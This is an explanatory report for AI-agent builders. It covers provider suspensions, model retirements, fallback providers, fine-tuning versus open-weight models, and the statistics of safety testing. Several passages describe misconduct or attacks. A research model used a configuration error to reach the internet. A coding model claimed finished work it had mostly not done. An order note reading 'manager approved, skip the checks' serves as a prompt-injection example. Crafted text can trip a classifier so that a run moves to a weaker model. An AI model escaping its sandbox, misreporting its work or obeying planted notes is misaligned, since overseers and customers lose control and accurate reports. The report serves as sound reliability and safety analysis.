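Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. As before, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of a coding agent's calls. The chance that a 40-step run includes at least one step by Opus 4.8 is then

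1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. A builder who had tested an agent on Fable 5 before the suspension would need to test it again.

### What builders lost in June

The press reported many reactions from Indian companies, which depend heavily on American models. Ashish Tandon, who heads the technology company Indusface, told NDTV that teams lost access overnight "with no warning and no recourse". Chandrakant Agrawal, head of AppSquadz, said in the same report that a sudden restriction could disrupt entire business processes that companies had redesigned around AI. Business Standard quoted several executives who concluded that India needs its own models.

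The loss of access is well documented, but neither report names a company whose product failed or estimates the damage. Few builders could have moved a finished agent to Fable 5 in three days, and those who had could go back to an older Claude model. Agrawal's warning is more plausible for a model that companies have used for a year, but the June order didn't involve such a model.

After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. If a future order let a provider keep serving only Americans, the shop might have to ask customers for proof of citizenship before answering their questions.

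### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a popular coding tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) attributes the decision to cancel Cursor's contract to a lack of trust. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice allowed, 76 days, but said it would not provide future models in the meantime.

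IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) also pointed to a commercial motive, arguing that the decision made access to models a competitive tool and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, the extension had no new end date. On 2 December the two companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family. The agreement includes stronger protections for the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but the companies haven't described them, and OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind.

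Existing models worked throughout, so the direct harm was probably a delay in getting new ones, above all GPT-6 Astra. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own API keys. This would not have fully replaced access through Cursor, because several of its most convenient features depend on model access that Cursor itself arranges (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

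Cursor's customers depended on two companies, and a dispute between them could have cut off developers who had broken neither company's terms. A team that spent the autumn moving its work elsewhere was preparing for a withdrawal that never happened.

### Pauses for safety

In September 2026 OpenAI halted work on its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause covered both training and inference (running the models), so it could have affected customers.

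OpenAI's 11-day pause seems not to have cut customers off from any model. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* also reports that internal use resumed. Neither report mentions customers losing a model. An earlier pause, in August, also left customers' service running, according to the technology site tbreak, which expected it to delay releases.

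A safety pause could still affect customers if the fault were in a model already on sale. The provider would then have reason to stop agents that use tools before most other uses.

### Outages

Outages are much shorter than the Fable 5 suspension, but they come without notice. A model that is available 99.5% of the time is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month.

A run can survive an outage because the scaffold stores the history. When the service returns, the scaffold can resend the history and continue from the last completed step. It must not restart the task, because if the service failed after `issue_refund` ran but before the model's closing message, restarting could refund the kettle twice. The shop can prevent this by making its payment system reject a second refund on the same item.

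### Retirement with six months' notice

Retirement gives builders the most notice, but it is permanent. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that on 11 June OpenAI announced the retirement of six models and all their dated snapshots. After 11 December, requests for these models will return an error instead of being redirected to a newer model. Fine-tuned versions stop on the same day, so a builder who paid to fine-tune GPT-5 on examples of well-handled refunds loses the resulting model.

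Moving to the recommended replacement can also change the bill. The table shows what the shop's 5,000 refunds a month cost at OpenAI's list prices, assuming five calls per refund, no caching, and the same number of tokens for the old and new models.

| Retiring model | Monthly cost | Recommended replacement | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $150 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $218 |
| GPT-5 mini | $30 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $109 |
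| GPT-5 nano | $6 | GPT-6 Luna | $11 |

A shop that uses GPT-5 mini could cut its bill to $11 by choosing Luna over Terra, if Luna handles refunds well enough. Both models are newer than GPT-5 mini, but the shop would have to test them on its own cases to know whether either follows the refund policy as well as GPT-5 mini does.

### Why switching takes work

According to TecAdmin, changing the model's name is enough to keep most programs running. Others break because they use a setting or interface that the new model doesn't support. GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" reasoning effort, which Terra and Luna don't, and GPT-6.2 Sol rejects requests that turn reasoning off. Terra can use tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses interface. Models from different companies differ more. For example, the shop can't force a first call to `get_order` on Claude Fable 5.1.

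Agrawal recommends hiding much of this behind an abstraction layer, which is code that translates the scaffold's requests into each provider's format. The layer solves the format problem, but two models may still interpret the same instruction differently. The shop's prompt contains workarounds for one model's faults, and its 3,000 clean test runs are evidence only about that model. Some teams therefore keep an old model for the agents that already work and use a newer one for new projects. They then have to maintain two sets of prompts and tests, and the old model's retirement date still applies.

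Switching in the middle of a run is even harder. The scaffold can pass the messages and tool results to another company's model, but not OpenAI's encrypted reasoning. The new model would receive the record of the kettle order lookup, but not the agent's reasoning for requesting a photograph.

### A second provider and automatic fallback

The most common advice after an incident like the one in June is to add a second provider. If two companies' models are each available 99.5% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for about a minute a month. But outages are not always independent, because two companies may rent machines from the same cloud.

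The second account also needs enough capacity. When a popular model disappears, many builders are likely to turn to the same few alternatives at once, and those providers may reject most requests from a new customer with a low rate limit. The builder has to arrange a higher limit beforehand.

With automatic fallback, the scaffold sends a request to a second model whenever the first returns an error. This works for outages and retired models. It would not have helped during Anthropic's bugs of August 2025, when the servers kept returning answers, some of them worse than usual.

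Falling back to another model also changes the agent, often when nobody is watching. Suppose the shop's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and fell back to Grok 4.20, which resisted far fewer planted instructions in McCauley and colleagues' tests. An order note reading "manager approved, skip the checks" would be much more likely to work, although the shop had changed nothing. Limits in the payment system apply whichever model makes the request, so a shop with strong limits has less to retest.

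Sometimes the provider chooses the fallback, as Anthropic does when it passes Fable 5 requests flagged by a classifier to Opus 4.8. Which model answers then depends on the text of the request, so someone who can add text to a prompt, for example through a customer note, could in principle trigger the classifier on purpose and move the run to the weaker model.

The backup therefore needs its own full set of tests, repeated whenever its provider updates it. Builders can also send it a small share of live work to check that it still works. At 2% of the shop's traffic, it would handle 100 refunds a month, which would soon expose a broken tool format. Rare faults could go unnoticed, because 100 refunds without an error are still consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

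### Open weights in reserve

Tandon told Business Standard that open-weight models that a company runs itself "cannot be revoked by anyone's directive". This is true of a copy already on the company's machines, and running such a copy is the only remedy that would still work if an order covered every hosted model at once. He also acknowledged that closed frontier models are more capable.

The gap between open-weight and hosted models depends on the model and the task. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B followed builders' rules slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6, while the much larger Qwen 3 235B did far worse. A single well-equipped server can hold Gemma's parameters, which take up 62 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A model of that size might be an adequate backup for a refund agent with a fixed workflow. A company that needs a frontier model to repair software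 would have to accept worse work until the hosted model came back.

The machines also cost money while idle, and the company becomes responsible for its own outages. Renting graphics processors only when needed is cheaper, but prices and waiting times may rise when other builders do the same. If the company instead uses an open-weight model hosted by another company, that host can still withdraw it.

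### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

A second provider protects the shop against losing a model. Many builders also hope it will protect them against errors, with the backup succeeding where the first model failed or one model checking the other's work.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether different models make different errors, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models, which a builder would most want to pair, had highly correlated errors even when different companies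 had built them.

The study used single questions, and agents can go wrong in more ways, for instance by misusing a tool. McCauley and colleagues found that rates of rule-breaking differed widely among models, which suggests that some faults are specific to one company's training. But rates alone don't show whether two models fail on the same cases.

That overlap matters most for a checker. Suppose the refund agent and a checker from another company each decide 5% of refunds wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of refunds, or about 12 of the 5,000 each month. If the checker is wrong on half of the refunds that the agent gets wrong, both are wrong on 125. Because a refund decision has only two outcomes, pay or refuse, the two models always agree when both are wrong, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal these errors.

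The shop can estimate the overlap from its own records before choosing a second model. On 400 past refunds that a person has already decided, each model would get about 20 wrong, and both would be wrong on about one of the same refunds if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on ten, the second model will catch only about half of the first one's mistakes.

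## Does training a model of one's own solve these problems?

A shop that fears losing access to its model, or whose agent makes mistakes when a customer writes "the tea maker", could train its own model for refunds. This involves two separate changes, since fine-tuning changes how a model behaves, while running an open-weight model on one's own machines changes who can alter it or switch it off. A builder can do either without the other. Customers who paid OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-5 never held a copy of the resulting model, and anyone can download an open-weight model and direct it with prompts alone.

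In 2023, the FireAct paper proposed fine-tuning as the remedy for the faults of prompted agents. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API and Meta's open-weight Llama models on GPUs they ran themselves.

### FireAct's method and results

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to train weaker models. They gave it a few worked examples and a Google search tool, and had it attempt questions from HotpotQA that require looking up facts and reasoning in several steps, such as whether Pavel Urysohn and Leonid Levin are known for the same type of work. GPT-4 wrote a thought, ran a search, read the result and repeated these steps until it had an answer, a pattern called ReAct. The team kept 500 trajectories that ended in the right answer and trained the smaller models to reproduce them. The tuned models then worked without any examples in the prompt.

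The test used 500 other HotpotQA questions and counted only answers that matched the expected one exactly.

| Model | Prompted, with search | Fine-tuned, with search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.2% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 22.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4 | 42.0% | Not tuned |

Every model improved with tuning, and the weakest improved most in proportion, with Llama-2-7B gaining 77% and GPT-3.5 gaining 25%. Each score has a standard error of about two points. Most of the gains are much larger than that, but tuned GPT-3.5 and prompted GPT-4 differ by only 2.8 points, so on this test the tuned model may have been about as good as GPT-4, which generated its training data. The paper's claim that a tuned Llama-2-13B could outperform prompted GPT-3.5 is similarly uncertain because it rests on a three-point difference.

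The training itself was cheap. Tuning GPT-3.5 cost around $10 per experiment. The team mostly tuned the Llama models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. One gaming graphics card processed 5.4 examples a second for Llama-2-7B, so 30 passes over the 500 trajectories would take about 46 minutes. Weaker models needed more examples. GPT-3.5 scored around 35% after training on only 100, while the Llama models couldn't even learn the ReAct format from 200.

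Tuning GPT-3.5 also cut the average time per question from 9.0 seconds to 2.7, and the cost from 0.26 cents to 0.22. OpenAI charged eight times as much per token for the tuned model, so the tuned agent must have used about a tenth as many tokens. Most of that reduction in tokens came from leaving the worked examples out of the prompt, which the scaffold sent again at every step.

Chen and colleagues tested robustness by making the search tool fail in half of all searches, returning either "None" or a random result from an earlier search. With "None", the prompted GPT-3.5 agent lost 33.8% of its score and the tuned agent lost 14.2%. With random results, the losses were 28.0% and 5.1%. Even with "None", the tuned agent scored 33.6%, slightly above the prompted agent with a working tool. The team suggests that the tuned agent lost less because its training trajectories contained useless searches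 and GPT-4's successful responses to them.

### What the experiments leave out

HotpotQA is a weak test of an agent. GPT-4 scored higher when it reasoned step by step without a search tool (45.0%) than when it could search (42.0%). A refund agent has to look up the order, apply a policy and change a record, and a quiz with one tool involves none of these steps. The team acknowledged that it had covered only one type of task.

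The benefits of tuning carried over to similar questions but not much further. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that a single Google search can't answer, tuning on HotpotQA raised Llama-2-7B's score from 11.2% to 35.2%. GPT-3.5 rose from 40.8% to 44.0%, a gain of four questions. On StrategyQA, whose answers are all yes or no, tuning on HotpotQA lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 59.0% to 52.0%. Even with StrategyQA trajectories added to its training data, tuned GPT-3.5 scored 55.5%, below the 61.0% of prompted GPT-3.5. Its score rose to 72.9% only after the training data also included examples in which GPT-4 reasoned without searching.

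In *Agent-FLAN*, a different group (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared a FireAct version of Llama-2-7B with the untuned model on HotpotQA, which the FireAct model had trained on, and on four kinds of task it had not: simulated science experiments, web browsing, tool use, and recognizing when to reply without using a tool. The FireAct model did better on HotpotQA, but it averaged 16.6 across the five tests, against 27.2 for the untuned model. It scored 9.3 against 27.4 on tool use, and 40.4 against 78.7 on recognizing when not to use a tool.

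Agent-FLAN proposes a rival method, and several of its tests used formats that FireAct's training data lacked. But a shop would create the same mismatch if it tuned a model on refunds and later added a tool for exchanges. Calling tools when none are needed is also a serious failure for a shop. A model tuned only on conversations that end in a tool call may request `issue_refund` when a customer writes to say thank you.

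Agent-FLAN rewrote the training trajectories as ordinary conversation and added examples of when not to use a tool, such as when a user asks a normal question while tools are available. The added examples raised the score for leaving tools alone from 84.5 to 89.1 without making the model worse at using them. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.7 on five tests, below prompted GPT-3.5 at 47.8 and GPT-4 at 55.1.

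FireAct also did not fully remove the dependence on OpenAI. Its Llama models needed GPT-4 only to write their training data, but its tuned GPT-3.5 needed OpenAI every time it answered.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning in 2026

Newer open-weight models can use tools before anyone tunes them, which changes what tuning adds. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, tuned six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They compared imitation, FireAct's approach, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. For each request, the model wrote eight responses, software scored them, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. A valid format counted for 20% of the score, the right tool for 30% and the right inputs for 50%.

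The training data came from three public collections, xLAM, Glaive and ToolACE. More than half of the xLAM examples need several tool calls at once. Glaive is mostly conversations and never needs more than one call at a time, and ToolACE mixes many kinds of request. The scores below are for models trained by imitation with LoRA, and a response counts as correct only if it reproduces every expected call.

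| Model and training data | Score on xLAM | Score on ToolACE | Score on Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, untuned | 66.0% | 19.9% | 42.0% |
| 0.6 billion, xLAM | 85.6% | 22.3% | 40.5% |
| 0.6 billion, Glaive | 45.5% | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| 0.6 billion, mixture of all three | 77.2% | 24.8% | 45.4% |
| 32 billion, untuned | 78.3% | 28.5% | 44.8% |
| 32 billion, xLAM | 88.7% | 28.5% | 43.4% |
| 32 billion, mixture of all three | 85.8% | 33.1% | 46.8% |

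A tiny tuned model beat an untuned one more than 50 times its size on the kind of task it was trained for. This is the strongest argument for tuning, since the small model is far cheaper and faster to run. But the same model got slightly worse on Glaive, and the version trained on Glaive lost 20 points on xLAM, probably because it had learned to make one function call at a time. A refund agent tuned on customers with one broken item might similarly struggle with a customer who has two. Training on a mixture of the datasets avoided the worst losses, but the resulting model scored a few points lower on a task than a model trained only for that task.

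Reinforcement learning did not solve this problem. Imitation was the best method in 15 of the 18 cases where the training and test data came from the same collection. When the data came from different collections, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did better in 29 of 54 comparisons, but its average advantage was under one point and it sometimes failed badly. After GRPO training on ToolACE, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on xLAM fell from 78.3% to 57.0%. GRPO also uses much more computing power for each example.

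Laskar and colleagues contradict FireAct on whether retraining all of a model's parameters works better than LoRA. In FireAct, Llama-2-7B scored 30.2% with full retraining and 26.2% with LoRA. In the study by Laskar and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 80.4% on xLAM with full retraining and 88.0% with LoRA. They suggest that LoRA better preserves what the model could already do. That would also explain the FireAct result, because Llama-2 had little skill with tools to lose.

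Laskar and colleagues work at Dialpad, a business communications company, and studied only one family of models. They scored only whether the model made the right tool calls, so their results don't show whether an agent can finish a task, which τ-bench tests.

The study compared tuned models only with other Qwen3 models, so it can't show whether a tuned 32-billion-parameter model would match a prompted frontier model. The existing comparisons are older and don't clearly favour tuning. Gupta and colleagues reported in 2025 that a prompted agent with well-chosen examples could compete with most of the best trained agents on AppWorld. They also argued that it costs too much to tune the largest models or to add the knowledge needed for new tasks after training.

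Switching to a newer base model can improve performance more than fine-tuning an old one. In the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral 2, as supplied by its developer, beat the fine-tuned DeepSWE-preview by 29 points. The two models differ in more than their training, but a team that had spent months tuning the weaker one could have gained those points by switching to the other.

### How far open-weight models lag

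A builder who wants to own the weights has to start from an open-weight model, and the best of these trail the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

Open models can lag further in particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months in judging the assembly of furniture from photographs. Developers may also train on material that resembles well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor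 of two. The post also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach open models through outside hosts, which may serve degraded versions.

If open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to eight months, how much that matters depends on the task. Once some hosted model handles refunds well enough, an open-weight model should do so within a year, and after that a shop gains little from renting a better one. A company that repairs software with an open-weight model would stay months behind competitors who rent the best model, because every improvement lets the agent take on harder bugs. Tuning can close some of the gap on one kind of task, as the small Qwen3 models show, but the owner of a closed model can tune its model too.

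### Why most teams still prompt

Few of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 used a tuned model. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, five tuned models by imitation and one, in scientific discovery, used reinforcement learning. Two of the five tuned routinely, for business-specific work where knowledge of the field improved results. The other three tuned only for large clients, when training data was available and the cost was justified. Four of the five also used untuned models alongside the tuned one.

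Two of the teams said that off-the-shelf models already met their needs. Others said that tuning takes a lot of work and ties the agent to one version of the base model, so each upgrade means paying to retrain. Prompts also need revision when the model changes, but a builder can edit and retest a prompt within minutes.

For a simple agent, computing is a small part of the cost of retraining. At the 8.7 cents per refund calculated earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, 500 example trajectories would cost about $44, and checking them at a minute each would take a person about eight hours. Finding examples of rare cases, such as a gift-card order with a missing delivery date, and repeating the 3,000 test runs that check the confirmation rule would cost more. Most of the teams had no benchmark set of their own, and without one a team can't easily tell whether a retrained model is better than the old one.

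However, four of the 20 cases had a fixed limit on response time, and three of those used tuned models. The fourth kept a closed model and relied on techniques such as caching. Pan and colleagues caution that four cases are too few to generalise from, but the pattern fits both FireAct's faster answers and the good results of very small tuned models. A voice agent that must reply within a second or two can't wait for a frontier model to reason, so training a small model for the task is worth the trouble.

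FireAct's advice is closer to this practice than its criticism of prompting suggests. The paper recommended prompting for new tasks, and fine-tuning once the task is known and there is a good way to prompt for it and enough data. Handling a shop's refunds meets all three conditions, while many of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied were still changing.

### What tuning and ownership each fix

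#### Robustness

Tuning makes an agent robust to the variations in its training data. FireAct's agent coped with useless search results, which GPT-4's trajectories probably contained. But when Kim and colleagues reworded the goals in ALFWorld, performance fell more for the model tuned on the standard phrasing than for the large prompted model. A shop would probably get better results from tuning on real messages, with their typos and unusual names for products, than on tidy examples written by another model. It would still have to guess which changes are coming. Owning the weights adds little robustness, except that nobody can change the serving software without the builder knowing.

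#### Control

Tuning, like an instruction, can make unconfirmed payments rarer but can't rule them out, so the payment system still needs its limit. Tuning also makes some changes harder. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a prompted agent needs one edit to its prompt, while a model trained on hundreds of 30-day decisions may keep applying the old rule. The shop can reduce this risk by training the model to look up the policy every time, on examples with several refund periods.

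A builder who runs their own model regains settings that providers have withdrawn. The builder can set the temperature, force a first call to `get_order`, and read the log probabilities, and can also see the whole prompt and the whole chain of thought. No provider adds hidden instructions or safety filters, so the builder has to supply any filters the agent needs.

#### Cost and delay

FireAct's saving depended on prompts full of examples, which newer models often don't need. Prompt caching has also made repeated text much cheaper. If neither agent needs examples, a tuned model that costs eight times as much per token as the untuned one is more expensive to run. Tuning now saves money mainly by letting a small model replace a much more expensive large one.

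Running the model oneself replaces a charge per token with a charge per hour. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, a suitable server costs $1,440 for a 30-day month. The shop's 5,000 refunds cost $435 a month on Opus 5.5 and about $11 on GPT-6 Luna. The server would become cheaper than Opus 5.5 at about 16,600 refunds a month and cheaper than Luna at about 650,000, if one machine could handle that many. This comparison leaves out the pay of the engineer who keeps the server running. Small builders therefore have little financial reason to leave cheap hosted models, but a company with millions of requests and idle graphics processors may have good reason to.

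#### Reproducibility

Repeating an agent's answers word for word requires the model's weights and a deterministic server, so it is possible only with a model of one's own. The builder also has to save the tuned model, because another training run on the same data may produce a slightly different one. LoRA makes the model easy to save. FireAct's LoRA add-on for Llama-2-7B took up 38 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a fully retrained copy.

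An agent that always gives the same answer to the same request may still give a different answer when a customer words it differently.

#### Dependence on a provider

Tuning a hosted model makes the builder more dependent on the provider, because the builder loses that investment when the provider withdraws the base model. Owning a tuned open-weight model protects the agent from withdrawals, but the builder still depends on other developers to release better open-weight models, and they can stop. Alibaba released the weights of the Qwen3 models that Laskar and colleagues tuned, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's later Qwen 3.6 Plus as available through an API.

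Builders who follow FireAct's method also need a strong model to write new training data, and the strongest models are closed. Anthropic, for example, restricts the use of Claude Fable 5 for distillation. A shop can avoid this by training on refunds that its own staff handled, or on trajectories from a capable open-weight model. In the study by Pan and colleagues, most of the teams that tuned models also kept an off-the-shelf model. The shop could use a small tuned model for routine refund requests, such as those for cracked kettles, and pass unusual ones to a hosted model. If the provider withdrew the hosted model, the shop could keep paying routine refunds and send the other requests to its staff.

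## What do these problems do to safety testing?

Before a shop lets a model pay refunds without supervision, it needs to know how often the model will pay the wrong amount or skip the confirmation step. Agents vary from run to run, so one good run provides almost no information about rare failures. Builders and providers also keep changing prompts, tools and models, so even a careful test's results may not apply to the current agent.

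### How many clean runs a test needs

Suppose an agent fails with probability ε on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all go well is (1 − ε)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out at 95% confidence, testers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − ε)^n = 0.05, which gives ε ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983. The approximation is poor for very small tests, where the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% after one clean run and 26% after ten.

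The table shows how many clean runs each bound requires and what they cost at the per-run prices worked out earlier for Claude Opus 5.5 (8.7 cents for a refund, $1.21 for a 40-step run with caching). The last column assumes that the runs happen one after another and take 8 minutes 40 seconds each.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs | Refund agent | 40-step agent | Time for 40-step runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
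| 1 in 100 | 299 | $26 | $362 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $261 | $3,600 | 18 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $2,600 | $36,200 | 6 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $26,100 | $362,000 | 5 years |

Good agents often fail these tests too. An agent that fails once in 3,000 runs is three times better than the second row requires, but has only a 37% chance of getting through 2,995 runs without a failure. An agent would have to fail less than about once in 28,000 runs to pass nine times out of ten. The shop could instead plan about 4,740 runs and allow one failure, but it has to decide that beforehand, because a tester who adds runs after every failure will eventually pass a bad agent.

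Kaur compared eight public sets of safety prompts with this standard. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to test for a harmful answer rate of 1 in 100, but even the largest, with 2,100, has fewer than the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur works at the research lab of a security company, which may profit from demand for better tests, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

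Testing alone can't show that an agent meets the safety standards of older industries. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. The regulator also requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, always behaving the same way given the same input, which builders of agents on hosted models can't offer.

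### When the runs aren't independent

The shop might write 120 test conversations and run each one 25 times, which makes 3,000 runs. If the agent mishandles one kind of request, it will tend to mishandle it in many of the 25 repeats, so the runs carry less information than their number suggests. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs per conversation and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth about 880, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290. If every conversation always passes or always fails, ρ is 1, and the runs are worth only 120. Kaur describes the correction as a first-order approximation. In the pass^k results discussed earlier, most agents reliably solved or reliably failed most tasks, so the true correlation may be well above 0.1.

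The shop would therefore learn more from new conversations than from further repeats, though it still needs some repeats to see which requests the agent handles inconsistently. Attacks by an expert tester are an extreme case, because Kaur counts a hundred messages as one trial if the expert adapts each to the last reply.

Test tasks can also differ from real ones. If customers ask for gift-card refunds but none of the 3,000 conversations mentions a gift card, a clean record is no evidence about how the agent handles those requests. Kaur compared the wording of two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

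Clean runs under human approval also may not show that an agent is safe without it. A builder might let an agent act alone after a fixed number of approved actions with no rejections. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that if the reviewer was catching the bad cases, the clean record is evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent. An agent acting alone would then lack the check that had been preventing failures.

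### One attempt in the test, many in use

Developers also test whether a model could complete a long and dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers. Complete successes are rare, so evaluators divide the task into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared starting point for each one. Failure in all of these runs does not rule out success in use, where an agent may try hundreds of times.

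*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much such a record shows about repeated attempts, which depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. For example, an agent might have 100 tries at a task with four milestones, and a 1% chance of passing each milestone on any try. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, its probability of finishing the task is about one in a million. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the probability is about 1.8%.

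The same test results can therefore support very different safety claims, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose evaluators run the agent ten times at each of four milestones, and it fails all 40 times. They want to show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found that these results support that claim for up to 169 tries if failures erase all progress, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. A scaffold that saves files and notes between runs helps the agent keep its progress, so adding memory can weaken a safety result that evaluators obtained without it.

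These figures also depend on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the evaluators' prepared position. The test can't show whether this is true.

### A result belongs to one configuration

A refund agent with read-only access to orders poses a different risk from the same agent with access to `issue_refund`. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the deployed system as the unit to assess, identified by its model version, scaffold, tools, access rights, hosting, accountable owner and date. A developer's published safety scores usually describe only the model.

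Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much such scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold. He tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), both directly and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into pieces, has separate model calls work on them and combines the results.

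The average effect hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A builder who knew only the average would have expected Llama 4's score to fall.

Much of this may come from the measurement rather than the models. The map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing the questions on, and in a separate experiment Gringras found that removing the options shifted scores on three of the five question sets by about 5 to 20 points. He also built most of his test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, although the map-reduce result holds without that model. His questions involved no harmful actions, so the study shows that a bare model's score may not carry over to an agent, but not that scaffolds make agents dangerous.

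Prompts and model updates also affect safety results. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, adding warnings to the system message reduced rule-breaking on average, and GPT 5.4 broke far fewer rules than GPT 5.2. An update that improves the average can still cause new failures, which the shop's 3,000 clean runs on the old model wouldn't reveal.

Faults outside the model can distort a test too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works, along with practitioners' reports, and concludes that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system and that gains in one component often don't improve the final result. In one set of trials it describes, a model handed in finished work every time, so a test that trusted the agent's own report would have recorded a perfect score. An independent check found that the model had solved only 44% of the tasks.

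### Retesting after a change

If every edit to the prompt required 3,000 new runs, few builders would keep up with testing. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked in *AGENT-RISK* how much of this testing a builder can avoid by using records of past runs.

Suppose the shop wants its payment system to reject refunds above $100. It can replay last month's conversations against the new rule, and they fall into three groups:

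- The refund was $100 or less. The new rule changes nothing, so the record already shows the result.
- The refund was larger, and the new rule ends the conversation there. The shop knows what happened up to that point and can decide how to count the lost refund.
- The refund was larger, and the agent may try again after the rejection. It might ask a manager, or it might split the payment into two of $60. The old records can't show which, because no agent had ever received this rejection.

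Zhao and colleagues tested the approach on a coding agent in an isolated environment. The records of 7,200 runs weren't enough to decide whether either of two rules for letting the agent retry was safe. They then restored the saved state of each run at the point where the rule being tested would have blocked it, and reran only the rest. This led to the same decisions as live tests of the two rules, with half as many calls to the agent. The team worked out the size of the live test afterwards, so the exact reduction in calls is uncertain.

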